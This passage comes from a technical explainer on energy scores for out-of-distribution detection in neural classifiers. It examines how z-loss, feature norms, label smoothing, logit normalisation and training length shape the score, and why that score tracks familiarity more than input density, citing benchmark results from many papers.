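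The penalty is smallest when L(x) = 0. The exponentials of the logits then add up to 1, so they are the class probabilities, and researchers call such a model self-normalised. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the cross-entropy, so even a tiny penalty can determine that constant. A flexible enough network can reach both the correct class probabilities and L(x) = 0 at every input that the training distribution produces.

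Z-loss therefore does identify the energy, but as the same number for common and rare training inputs. The split shows what this means for the mean logit:

m(x) = −log K − KL(u‖p(x))

The mean logit is negative and falls further where the network is more certain, which cancels the effect that confidence would otherwise have on L. Stollenwerk and colleagues found negative mean logits in their models trained with z-loss. A linear last layer can only approximate this relation between the mean logit and certainty, because its mean logit is a linear function of the features.

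Kim shows that such a penalty can move L substantially with little effect on perplexity. Kim trained the released GPT-2 for another 4,800 steps with and without z-loss, using a target of log K (10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary) instead of the conventional 0. L was typically about 34 from the target without the penalty and about 5 with it. Perplexity was 21.05 without it and 21.07 with it, a difference about twice the variation between runs.

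A detector that uses the energy of a perfectly self-normalised model could not rank familiar inputs, since their energies would all be 0. Outside the training distribution, the penalty does not constrain L, so L could be above or below 0. Where L is above 0, the energy is negative, and the detector would treat the input as more familiar than the training data.

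## Feature norm and training choices in the energy score

When the mean logit is near zero, L(x) depends on how far the logits spread around it. For given class weights, the spread depends on the length and direction of the feature vector h(x). Training choices can change both, even when the data stay the same.

### Length and direction

In a linear last layer, the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos θ_k(x) + b_k

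where ‖w_k‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖h(x)‖ is the feature norm and θ_k(x) is the angle between the two vectors. The feature norm is the same for every class, so apart from the biases it multiplies all the logits by one factor. The cosines differ between classes and mostly decide which class wins.

Suppose the layer has no biases, and multiply the feature vector by a number s without changing its direction. If the logits at s = 1 are a_1 to a_K, then

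L(s) = log Σ exp(s·a_k)

The slope of L(s) is the average of the a_k, weighted by the softmax probabilities at that s. The second derivative is the variance of the a_k under the same probabilities, which is never negative, so L is convex in s. At s = 0 all the probabilities are equal, so the slope is the plain average of the a_k. If the mean logit is zero, this slope is zero, and convexity then means that L cannot fall as s grows from 0, so lengthening the feature vector never raises the energy.

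Take the logits s·(1, 0, −1).

| s | Top softmax probability | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10.00 |

The predicted class is the same for every s above 0. Between s = 4 and s = 10, the top probability rises by less than 0.02, while L rises by 5.98. For large s, L nearly equals the top logit, which grows in proportion to the feature norm.

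This result depends on the logits having zero mean. The logits s·(−1, −2, −3) give the same softmax probabilities as s·(1, 0, −1) at every s, but their L falls from −0.59 at s = 1 to −3.98 at s = 4, so longer feature vectors have higher energy. Biases can also break the result for short feature vectors, because the slope of L at s = 0 is then an average of the logits' slopes weighted by the softmax of the biases, and this average can be negative.

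### Which part detects unfamiliar images

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well the feature vector's norm and direction each detect OOD inputs. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on six OOD sets. They compared three scores: the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class weight vector, the feature norm, and the top logit, which is roughly the product of the first two because the class weight vectors end up with similar lengths.

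With ordinary training, the AUROC was 81.78% for the cosine, 56.93% for the norm, 80.96% for the top logit, 81.08% for the energy score and 76.21% for the top softmax probability. So almost all of the detection came from the direction, and multiplying the cosine by the norm lowered the AUROC slightly.

They then changed the training. A cosine classifier computes its logits from the cosines alone, multiplied by a constant, so the feature norm has no effect on the cross-entropy. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Center loss adds a term that pulls the features of each class towards their mean. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six OOD sets.

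| Last layer and loss | Cosine | Norm | Norm times cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 |
| Linear, focal loss | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 |
| Linear, center loss | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 |
| Cosine, focal loss | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 |
| Cosine, center loss | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 |

All six rows use the same training images, so the density is the same. But across them, the feature norm ranges from worse than chance to the best single signal in its row. Zhang and Xiang suggest that a linear layer lets the network reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy images while neglecting hard ones, and that a cosine classifier prevents this.

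Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason why the norm should work. They use the sum of the absolute activations instead of the Euclidean length, and show that under certain conditions it equals the top logit of a classifier hidden in the network. They form this classifier by replacing every positive class weight with +1 and every other weight with −1. If the activations are (3, 2, 0) and the signs for the true class are (+, +, −), the hidden logit for that class is 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, the same as the sum of the activations. For a class with signs (+, −, −) it is 1. Activations cannot be negative after the usual rectifier, so no class's logit can exceed the sum, and it equals the sum only if all of the class's negative signs fall on inactive features. On this account the norm is a confidence value, and its derivation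 does not involve the density of the inputs.

Their experiments with labels support this. They trained an 18-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs under five labellings:

- the true classes
- a separate class for each photograph
- a separate class for each photograph, with randomly altered copies sharing its class
- random binary labels
- one label for everything

The norm separated the training photographs from OOD images even when the labels were random. It failed to do so only under the last labelling, which gave the network nothing to tell apart. However, the separation carried over to new CIFAR-10 photographs only when images with the same label were related in content. With random labels, the norm reflected which photographs the network had memorised. New photographs come from the same distribution as the training ones, so a score that followed the density should have been similar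 for both.

The plain norm's performance also varies widely between networks. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found an average AUROC of 92.40% for the norm, against 86.7% for the energy score. On a 50-layer ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of one class together, the norm scored only 57.99%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while the energy score reached 90.42%. Dividing the norm by the number of active features raised its AUROC to 92.32%.

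Müller and Hein found published ImageNet networks in which OOD images can have longer feature vectors than familiar ones, contrary to the common explanation that unfamiliar images have shorter ones. They object that the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from simple networks trained for very long. The choice of layer also matters, so *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measures the norm at several depths and uses the depth that best separates training images from distorted copies of them.

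Longer feature vectors are not more common either. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found no correlation between their norm and their likelihood. When the model was fitted only to the directions of the feature vectors, likelihood correlated strongly with the norm. In that network, long vectors tended to point in common directions. This suggests that the norm is linked to learned features, but not to the density of whole feature vectors.

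### Feature changes that leave the energy unaltered

A change in the features that alters no logit also leaves the energy unchanged. These changes make up the null space of the last layer, which Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) analyse in *FEVER-OOD*. Such changes always exist when there are more features than classes. One of their networks has 128 features, so its null space has at least 118 dimensions with 10 classes and at least 28 with 100 classes.

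Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The feature vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) both give logits of 3 and −3, and therefore the same energy. The second vector has a norm of 5 instead of 3, but its cosine with the first class's weight vector is 0.6 instead of 1, so the product of norm and cosine is still 3. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) to either vector leaves the energy unchanged. If the energy were a log-density of the features, all these vectors would have the same density, however large the multiple.

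Some feature changes outside the null space still have little effect on the logits. The smallest singular value of the weight matrix is the minimum factor by which the last layer scales such a change. If this value is small, two very different feature vectors can have nearly the same logits. Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose a penalty that increases it and an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the logits.

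They tested both on detectors that already train with synthetic outliers. For one of them, VOS, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.30% to 29.89% when the extra layer reduced 128 features to 96, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.48%. But reducing the features to 10, which leaves no null space after the new layer, gave 37.18%, worse than the original. With CIFAR-100 and 100 features, VOS did not improve (73.02% against 72.44%), but another detector did, from 50.96% to 42.77%. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the differences may be noise.

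The extra layer cannot eliminate the blind spot in the original features either. Two consecutive linear layers still form one linear map from 128 features to 10 logits, and its null space has at least 118 dimensions regardless of the intermediate width. Where the method helps, it probably changes the features the network learns or where the synthetic outliers fall.

### Rescaling the logits of a trained network

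One can also change the energy after training. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply all the logits of an input by a factor S(x) before computing the energy. They keep the original logits for classification, so the predictions do not change. The factor is

S(x) = (sum of all activations / sum of the strongest activations)²

where the user chooses what fraction of the activations counts as strongest. If only the single strongest counts, the activations (2, 1, 1) give S = (4/2)² = 4 and (4, 0, 0) give S = 1. Inputs whose activations are spread over many features thus receive a larger factor. Doubling every activation leaves S unchanged, so S depends only on the direction of the feature vector.

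On CIFAR-100, this reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 68.45% to 37.55%, and on CIFAR-10 from 26.55% to 12.13%. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, the FPR95 fell from 38.40% to 16.88% for OOD images very unlike ImageNet, and from 68.56% to 59.26% for more similar ones. The improvement comes from giving more weight to the direction, which is consistent with Zhang and Xiang's results on ordinary linear layers.

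Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, instead limit extreme activations. They set a typical range using the means and standard deviations stored in the network's batch normalisation layers, and move any value outside that range to its nearest edge. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 was up to 5.11 percentage points lower than with the best earlier method.

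Zhu and colleagues chose the energy score because it is "provably aligned with the density of inputs", but their own result fits poorly with that reason. They describe extreme features as rare in training, so an input that has them should have a low density, and therefore a low log-density. Moving the features back into the typical range improves detection, even though it removes that information.

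### Longer training

Once a network classifies the training examples correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues studied this for linear classifiers on separable data, which some linear classifier can label without error. They proved that under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges.

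The loss determines L for a picture with one true class among ten when the other nine classes have equal probabilities and the mean logit is zero.

| Loss on the picture | Probability of the true class | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 4.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 6.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 8.20 |

Reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.001 raises L by 4.09. If exp(L) is read as an unnormalised density, its value for this picture has grown about 60-fold, although the data have not changed. The partition function Z also changes, so the normalised density may have risen or fallen.

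Longer training also makes the logits larger, which widens the gaps in L between inputs. Once the top logits dominate, doubling all logits turns a gap of 5 in L into a gap of about 10, and an apparent density ratio of about 150 into one of about 22,000. Doubling can also change which input has the higher L. Logits of (2, 2, −4) give L = 2.69 and logits of (2.5, −1.25, −1.25) give 2.55, so the first input seems more familiar. After doubling, the values are 4.69 and 5.00, so the second input seems more familiar.

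Weight decay opposes logit growth, so the size of the logits also depends on the decay constant. Park and colleagues observed that the feature norm can fall during training with weight decay while familiar and OOD images remain well separated. Detection therefore doesn't require a large absolute norm.

*Unleashing Mask* reports that, in various settings, a network detects OOD inputs better at an intermediate stage of training than at the end. It attributes the later decline to the network learning atypical training examples. The score changes between these stages while the training distribution stays fixed, so the score could match the log-density up to a constant at no more than one of them.

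### Label smoothing

Many training recipes use label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class slightly below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the true-class logit and each of the others, log(0.91/0.01) = 4.51, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

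With a mean logit of zero, L is minus the average log-probability, so a perfectly fitted training input has

L = −(log 0.91 + 9·log 0.01) / 10 = 4.15

This holds for every such input, rare or common. A smoothing of 0.05 would give 4.77, and 0.2 would give 3.54. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the value is 9.20. The training recipe therefore determines the energy of the training data, much as it does with z-loss.

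Other inputs can exceed this value. If the layer has no biases, an unfamiliar image whose feature vector is 1.5 times that of a perfectly fitted training image has an L of 6.10. A detector would accept it as more familiar than any perfectly fitted training image. How often this happens depends on the features the network learns, since the smoothed loss constrains only the training inputs.

### Normalising the logits or the features

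Wei and colleagues proposed logit normalisation in 2022 to stop the network from lowering its loss by enlarging the logits. During training, they divide the logit vector by its norm and by a fixed temperature, then compute the cross-entropy from the result. At test time, they use the unnormalised logits.

Adding a constant to all the logits of an input now usually changes the loss, because it changes the length by which the network divides. When an input's label is certain, the loss is minimised at a mean logit of zero, since any other mean adds length without separating the true class from the rest. But multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change the loss, and the number can differ from input to input. The logits (1, 0, −1), (4, 0, −4) and (10, 0, −10) have exactly the same loss, with L equal to 1.41, 4.02 and 10.00. L is therefore still not identified, because the loss now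 leaves the scale of each input's logits free instead of their shift.

The measured effect of logit normalisation on detection depends on the architecture. Zhang and Xiang compared logit-normalised networks with the energy score of ordinary ones. In their 40-layer network, normalisation raised AUROC from 90.48% to 96.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.08% to 85.73% on CIFAR-100, where the 85.73% figure had been reported by Wei and colleagues. With two other architectures on CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered AUROC, from 83.65% to 77.79% for a 34-layer residual network and from 83.21% to 81.82% for a DenseNet. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two ways the features of logit-normalised networks collapse and proposes a modified loss to prevent them.

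*Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, 2023) instead normalises feature vectors to length 1 during training and removes the normalisation at test time. The original length is then a good indicator of uncertainty, much better than after ordinary training. According to Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), normalising during training frees the norm from constraints that minimising cross-entropy would otherwise impose. An 18-layer network needed only 60 passes through the training data for competitive results.

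The norm is better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs when the loss ignores it, plausibly because ordinary training adjusts the norm to reduce the loss on easy examples. This obscures the information the norm would otherwise carry about the input.

### The same data under different recipes

Published classifiers give a rough idea of the combined effect of these choices. Müller and Hein's results include five vision transformers of the same size, all pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The last two columns give the average FPR95 over five OOD sets.

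| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 44.6 | 30.7 |
| MIIL | 84.3 | 48.0 | 35.0 |
| AugReg | 84.5 | 46.5 | 33.7 |
| AugReg, second version | 85.1 | 55.3 | 45.9 |
| DeiT3 | 86.7 | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Detection by energy is worst for the most accurate network and best for the least accurate. The training recipes differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from the table which difference is responsible.

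ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, shows an even larger difference. The energy figures that Djurisic and colleagues list for one set of ImageNet weights average 50.5% FPR95 over the same five OOD sets. Müller and Hein measured 95.9% with another set. The top softmax probability averages 57.1% with the first set and 72.0% with the second, so energy is the better detector with the first but far worse with the second. The two evaluations may differ slightly, but that could hardly explain a gap of 45 points. A third ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's comparison, trained with a contrastive loss, had 47.3% with energy.

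The energy score had a higher FPR95 than the top softmax probability in 18 of the 44 networks, and the average FPR95 of the two scores was almost equal. The advantage reported in 2020 therefore does not hold for ImageNet classifiers in general.

### Which energies can be compared

The energies of two inputs can be meaningfully compared only if the same network computed both, with the same weights and image preprocessing. Neither low training loss nor high accuracy guarantees that the resulting ranking is useful, so it needs to be tested on OOD inputs like those the detector will receive. Even within one network, classes can differ in their typical feature norm, so an energy gap between a cat image and a horse image may partly reflect their classes rather than how closely each image resembles the training data.

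Energies from different networks have no common scale. Suppose one ten-class network is trained with label smoothing of 0.1, and another is trained without smoothing until its loss on typical pictures is 0.001. If the mean logit is zero in both, well-fitted pictures have L = 4.15 in the first network and about 8.20 in the second. A threshold of 6 would then reject nearly all familiar pictures in the first and accept nearly all of them in the second. The average energies that Gholami and colleagues use to rank pre-trained networks also lack a common scale.

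The same applies to checkpoints of a single network. If the average energy of a dataset falls during fine-tuning, the network may have learned features that suit the data, or its logits may merely have grown. Anyone who retrains a classifier with a new loss, optimiser or number of steps needs to reset the threshold.

One remedy is to replace the energy with a percentile, the share of held-out familiar inputs whose L is lower. This puts all networks on the same scale, so a threshold at the fifth percentile accepts about 95% of familiar inputs in each. The networks can still differ in which inputs they accept, because converting to percentiles doesn't change how each network ranks them.

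## When the energy score agrees with familiarity and when it does not

Within a single network, the energy score often ranks familiar images above foreign ones, although training on labels does not require the score to reflect their density. A simpler explanation is familiarity, the extent to which an input shows features the network learned from its training data. The three-animal network has presumably learned features for fur, ears and legs, so a photograph of a horse activates many of them and a brain scan few.

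Researchers also use "familiarity" more loosely. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) deals with classifiers that must reject inputs from new classes. It uses "familiarity score" for any number that ranks inputs by whether they belong to a trained class, such as the top softmax probability. This use of the term describes what a score is for, while familiarity in the sense of learned features may explain why the score works.

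An image can have high density but low familiarity, or low density but high familiarity. If a wildlife camera produces thousands of nearly black night pictures, these have a high density but show few of the features the classifier has learned. A sharp close-up of a cat in an odd pose is rare but shows many of them.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit volume, so it changes when we measure volume differently. Suppose one file format stores each pixel's light intensity v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another stores the same pictures using √v. Switching to the second format multiplies the density by 2√v for each stored value, because the square root spreads dark values apart and squeezes bright ones together. The factor is 0.2 at v = 0.01 and 1.8 at v = 0.81.

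A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If a dark picture has all values near 0.01 and a bright one has all values near 0.81, the change of format multiplies the bright picture's density relative to the dark one's by 9 for each value, or by about 10²⁹³¹ in total.

A classifier can read the second format if it squares the values first. Each picture's logits, and therefore its L(x), are then the same in both formats, but its log-density changes by an amount that varies from picture to picture. L(x) can therefore match the log-density, up to a constant, in at most one of the two formats.

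Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine how such changes of coordinates affect detection. They conclude that using densities to find anomalies relies on strong assumptions that people rarely state, and that better estimation would not remove the problem. In the example with two bell curves, we can replace x with the share of the data that lies below x. The new coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the density is exactly 1 throughout, so x = 2 and x = 6 are now equally dense. The region above x = 5 still holds very little of the data, but it now occupies only the last 0.0007 of the interval.

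A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because the same factor appears in both and cancels. Li and colleagues point out that the probability that an input is OOD depends on such a ratio, the density of the OOD source divided by that of the familiar one, so the familiar density alone does not determine it.

### Density models can prefer foreign images

According to Grathwohl and colleagues, Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep generative models can assign higher densities to OOD images than to images like their training data. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10, against photographs of house numbers. With its log-density as the score, Glow had an AUROC of 0.05, meaning that it gave a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 95% of random pairs.

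A poor fit can cause this, but even a perfect density can behave the same way. Suppose familiar inputs have 3,072 independent coordinates, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs differ only in having half the standard deviation. The squared length of a familiar input is about 3,072, give or take 80, and that of an OOD input is about 768. The familiar inputs' log-density is a constant minus half the squared length, so it is about 1,152 higher for the OOD inputs. As a familiarity score, the true density would therefore have an AUROC of practically 0.

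The density in this example is highest where all coordinates are zero, but the source practically never produces an input near that point because the region around it has so little volume. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Grathwohl and colleagues propose a score meant to account for this. They reason that a high-density point outside the typical set is surrounded by points of much lower density, so the score penalises inputs where the log-density has a steep slope. For JEM, this score detected OOD images much better than the likelihood did. It would fail in the bell-curve example, where the slope equals the input's distance from zero and is smaller for the OOD inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues also found it unreliable for models such as Glow.

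A worse density model can be a better detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, with familiar inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also gives low scores to familiar inputs far to the left. If we move the model's centre far to the left, the score falls steadily from left to right, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. No score can do better on this example, although the model now gives the familiar data almost no density.

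They found the same conflict in the features of a 50-layer ImageNet network. They fitted one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar data got worse and OOD detection improved at every step. Among normalising flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

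### Why unfamiliar inputs often have high energy

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) named the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that logit-based scores succeed at detecting new classes because they respond to the absence of learned features rather than to anything new. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides detailed evidence for a mechanism that could produce this behaviour.

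They hypothesize that a network's predictions move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best prediction is the proportion of each class among the training labels.

They tested it on eight datasets, mostly of images, with several network designs and loss functions. The shifted data included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet classes and product reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by how well a small classifier could distinguish the training data from the shifted data, and used relative entropy to measure how close the network's predictions were to the constant. The easier the two datasets were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

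Kang and colleagues also found that each layer passed on a weaker signal for rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images than for ordinary images, and that this weakening accumulated in the later layers. A smaller share of the feature vector lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most. When little signal is left, the output depends mostly on the biases, which on their own produced an output close to the class proportions. The pattern was similar in a 50-layer ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

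This can happen to a feature vector of normal length. Suppose the next layer responds to the first two of three features and ignores the third. A familiar input's feature vector, (4, 3, 0), has length 5, and all of it gets through. A foreign input's vector, (1, 0, 5), is slightly longer, but only a component of length 1 gets through.

When an unfamiliar input sends almost no signal to the last layer, its logits are close to the biases. With equally common classes and biases of zero, L(x) is then close to log K, the lowest value it can take when the mean logit is zero. Familiar inputs activate the features, so their logits spread out and their L is higher. The energy score therefore ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs correctly in this case, without any information about density.

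This explanation needs several things to be true of the network and the data:

- Foreign inputs must activate the features that affect the logits less than familiar inputs do.
- L(x) must fall as the features weaken. It can rise instead if the mean logit is strongly negative on familiar inputs, as in the language models trained with Adam. Kang and colleagues note that many constant outputs minimise cross-entropy and that all of them give the same softmax probabilities, so the loss does not settle this.
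- The classes must be reasonably balanced. Suppose 99% of the training labels belong to one of two classes, and the mean logit is zero. An input with no features at all gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and an L of 2.31. A familiar picture of the rare class, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, has an L of only 0.78.

The evidence is also limited as an account of OOD detection. The shifts changed how the inputs looked but kept the same classes, whereas most tests of the energy score use new classes. The measured distances are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show how well a score would separate individual images. Kang and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of likelihood under the training distribution, but they measured how easily a classifier separates two datasets. They acknowledge that even a subset of the training data can look strongly shifted on this measure if its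 images share a particular feature.

### What the detection results are evidence for

The main evidence in the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues comes from one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six sets of OOD images. iSUN, Places365 and both versions of LSUN consist mostly of scenes. The figures are percentages.

| OOD images | FPR95, top softmax probability | FPR95, energy | AUROC, top softmax probability | AUROC, energy |
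|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, while the average AUROC rose by one. FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds. On textures and house numbers, the energy score had the lower FPR95 but also the lower AUROC, so at some other thresholds it must have accepted more of these images than softmax confidence did.

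Another result in the paper bears on the mean logit. Liu and colleagues raised the temperature T from 1 to 1,000 and found that familiar and OOD images became harder to separate. At a high temperature, the negative energy is approximately

T·log K + m(x) + (variance of the logits) / (2T)

As the temperature rises, the first term stays the same for all inputs and the last one shrinks towards zero, so the score increasingly ranks inputs by their mean logit. Cross-entropy does not constrain the mean logit. If the mean logit contained the log-density, and density separated the images, a high temperature should not have hurt detection so much.

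JEM's log-density ranks inputs by the same formula as the energy score, but JEM's training included a likelihood term. The next table gives AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The energy figures come from Liu and colleagues and the others from Grathwohl and colleagues.

| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log-density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
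| JEM, log-density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, top softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary network, top softmax probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary network, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The energy score detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, although its classifier was not trained to model a density. JEM was trained to model one, and its log-density reached 0.67. If the energy score worked because it followed the density, JEM's likelihood term should have improved detection. JEM's approximate sampler may have left its L(x) far from the true log-density, or the true log-density may be a poor detector of house numbers. In either case, we cannot infer from a high AUROC that a score follows the density.

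But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the likelihood term, because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their networks and the two groups trained their networks differently. The ordinary networks in the table also differ from each other. On house numbers, the softmax score of one had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score of the other. A cleaner test would train one architecture with and without the likelihood term and compare the energy scores.

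### Near and far OOD images in later tests

Many researchers now separate near OOD images, which resemble the training data, from far ones. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tested the plain energy score of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC averaged 87.58% on two near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and 91.21% on four far sets. Among the far sets, handwritten digits were the easiest to detect (94.32%) and Places365 the hardest (89.25%).

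Guglielmo and Masana also applied the log-sum-exp formula to the activations of hidden layers in place of the logits. With the best layer for each OOD set, AUROC rose to 90.25% on near sets and 96.00% on far ones. Hidden activations do not stand for classes, so the joint model of inputs and labels gives no reason to read these scores as densities. The scores can still separate the images well, but this is not a usable detector because choosing the best layer requires the OOD images. In some layers the OOD images had the lower energy, and they reported whichever direction worked. When they combined all layers with a nearest-neighbour method that needs no OOD images, average AUROC was 85.09% on near sets and 88.98% on far ones, lower than with the logits alone.

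OOD detection is harder on ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks of several designs, using the energy score and three other scores computed from the logits. The average FPR95 was above 60%, so at this threshold the detectors accepted most of the OOD images. The results of Djurisic and colleagues show that near OOD sets are much harder than far ones here too.

Language classifiers can do even worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of familiar pairs correctly. The FPR95 of its uncertainty scores exceeded 95% on a similar dataset from another source and 92% on one built from questions and answers. But the first dataset uses the same three labels, so accepting its sentence pairs need not be a mistake if the model classifies them accurately.

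People judge which OOD images are near and which are far, and a network's features need not match that judgement. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) adapted an 18-layer ImageNet network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The study used flowers as near OOD images, and cars and textures as far ones. The table gives AUROC for three scores, none of which used OOD images in training.

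| Training and score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, top softmax probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class, highest probability | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The energy score barely separated leaves from cars. It improved on softmax confidence by at most 0.034, which Shah calls meaningful, and it did slightly worse on flowers. The values below 0.5 need some caution. The paper's text gives 0.58 for softmax confidence on flowers, which is close to 1 minus the value in the table, so one of the two may come from a score with the wrong sign.

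The last row uses a different loss, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this loss, so a perfect solution has only one possible set of logits. Each logit is the log-odds of its class given the picture, which depends on the class probabilities and not on how common the picture is. In Shah's test, then, a loss that determines every logit improved detection considerably without modeling the density.

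### Common pictures with unclear labels

Suppose the three-animal network has a mean logit of zero, and a common kind of training picture shows a blurred animal that could equally be a cat or a dog. The network gives such a picture probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so its L is 1.78. A clear picture with probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 has an L of 3.54. If the data density is 100 times as high at the blurred picture as at the clear one, the blurred picture's log-density is 4.6 higher, but its L is 1.76 lower. The network has fitted both pictures correctly, so more training data would not reverse this order.

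Unclear labels do not always raise the energy. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is given a photograph of a desk with a laptop on it. If the desk and laptop classes each have a logit of 15 and all others have 0, the top softmax probability is only 0.5, but L is 15.69. If only the laptop class has a logit of 15, the top probability is 0.9997 and L is 15.00. The photograph of two objects would therefore count as more familiar by the energy score, but would be flagged as unfamiliar by softmax confidence.

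Real networks seem to lower the logits of images to which several labels apply. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs in ImageNet. These photographs were clearly more uncertain than other ImageNet photographs on several kinds of uncertainty score. The logit-based scores separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, even though the photographs come from the same source as the training data.

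### Inputs far outside the normal range

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. If we multiply an input by a growing number s, it eventually stays within one piece, where each logit has the form a_k·s + d_k. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves the related result that the outputs of large trained ReLU networks approach linear functions along every direction from the origin.

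Suppose the logits far out are 2s + 1, s and −s. At s = 10, the top softmax probability is 0.99998 and L is 21. At s = 100, L is 201. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU networks can have arbitrarily high softmax confidence on OOD inputs, a result Liu and colleagues mention in motivating the energy score. The energy score has the same problem in this example. If the mean logit is zero everywhere, the slopes a_k add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, so L grows without limit and the detector accepts the input as more and more familiar.

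A per-input shift can correct the energy without changing the confidence. If we subtract 3s from all three logits, they become 1 − s, −2s and −4s. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but L is now about −9 at s = 10 and −99 at s = 100. A ReLU network can compute one shift that works in every direction, such as a large multiple of the sum of the absolute input values. The altered network would reject all sufficiently distant inputs while making the same confident predictions about them.

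Image detectors have some protection because pixel values have a fixed range. The problem is more serious for measurements without a fixed range, such as sensor readings or table entries. It does not contradict the results of Kang and colleagues, because their shifted images mostly had unfamiliar content at a normal scale.

### Foreign inputs with learned features

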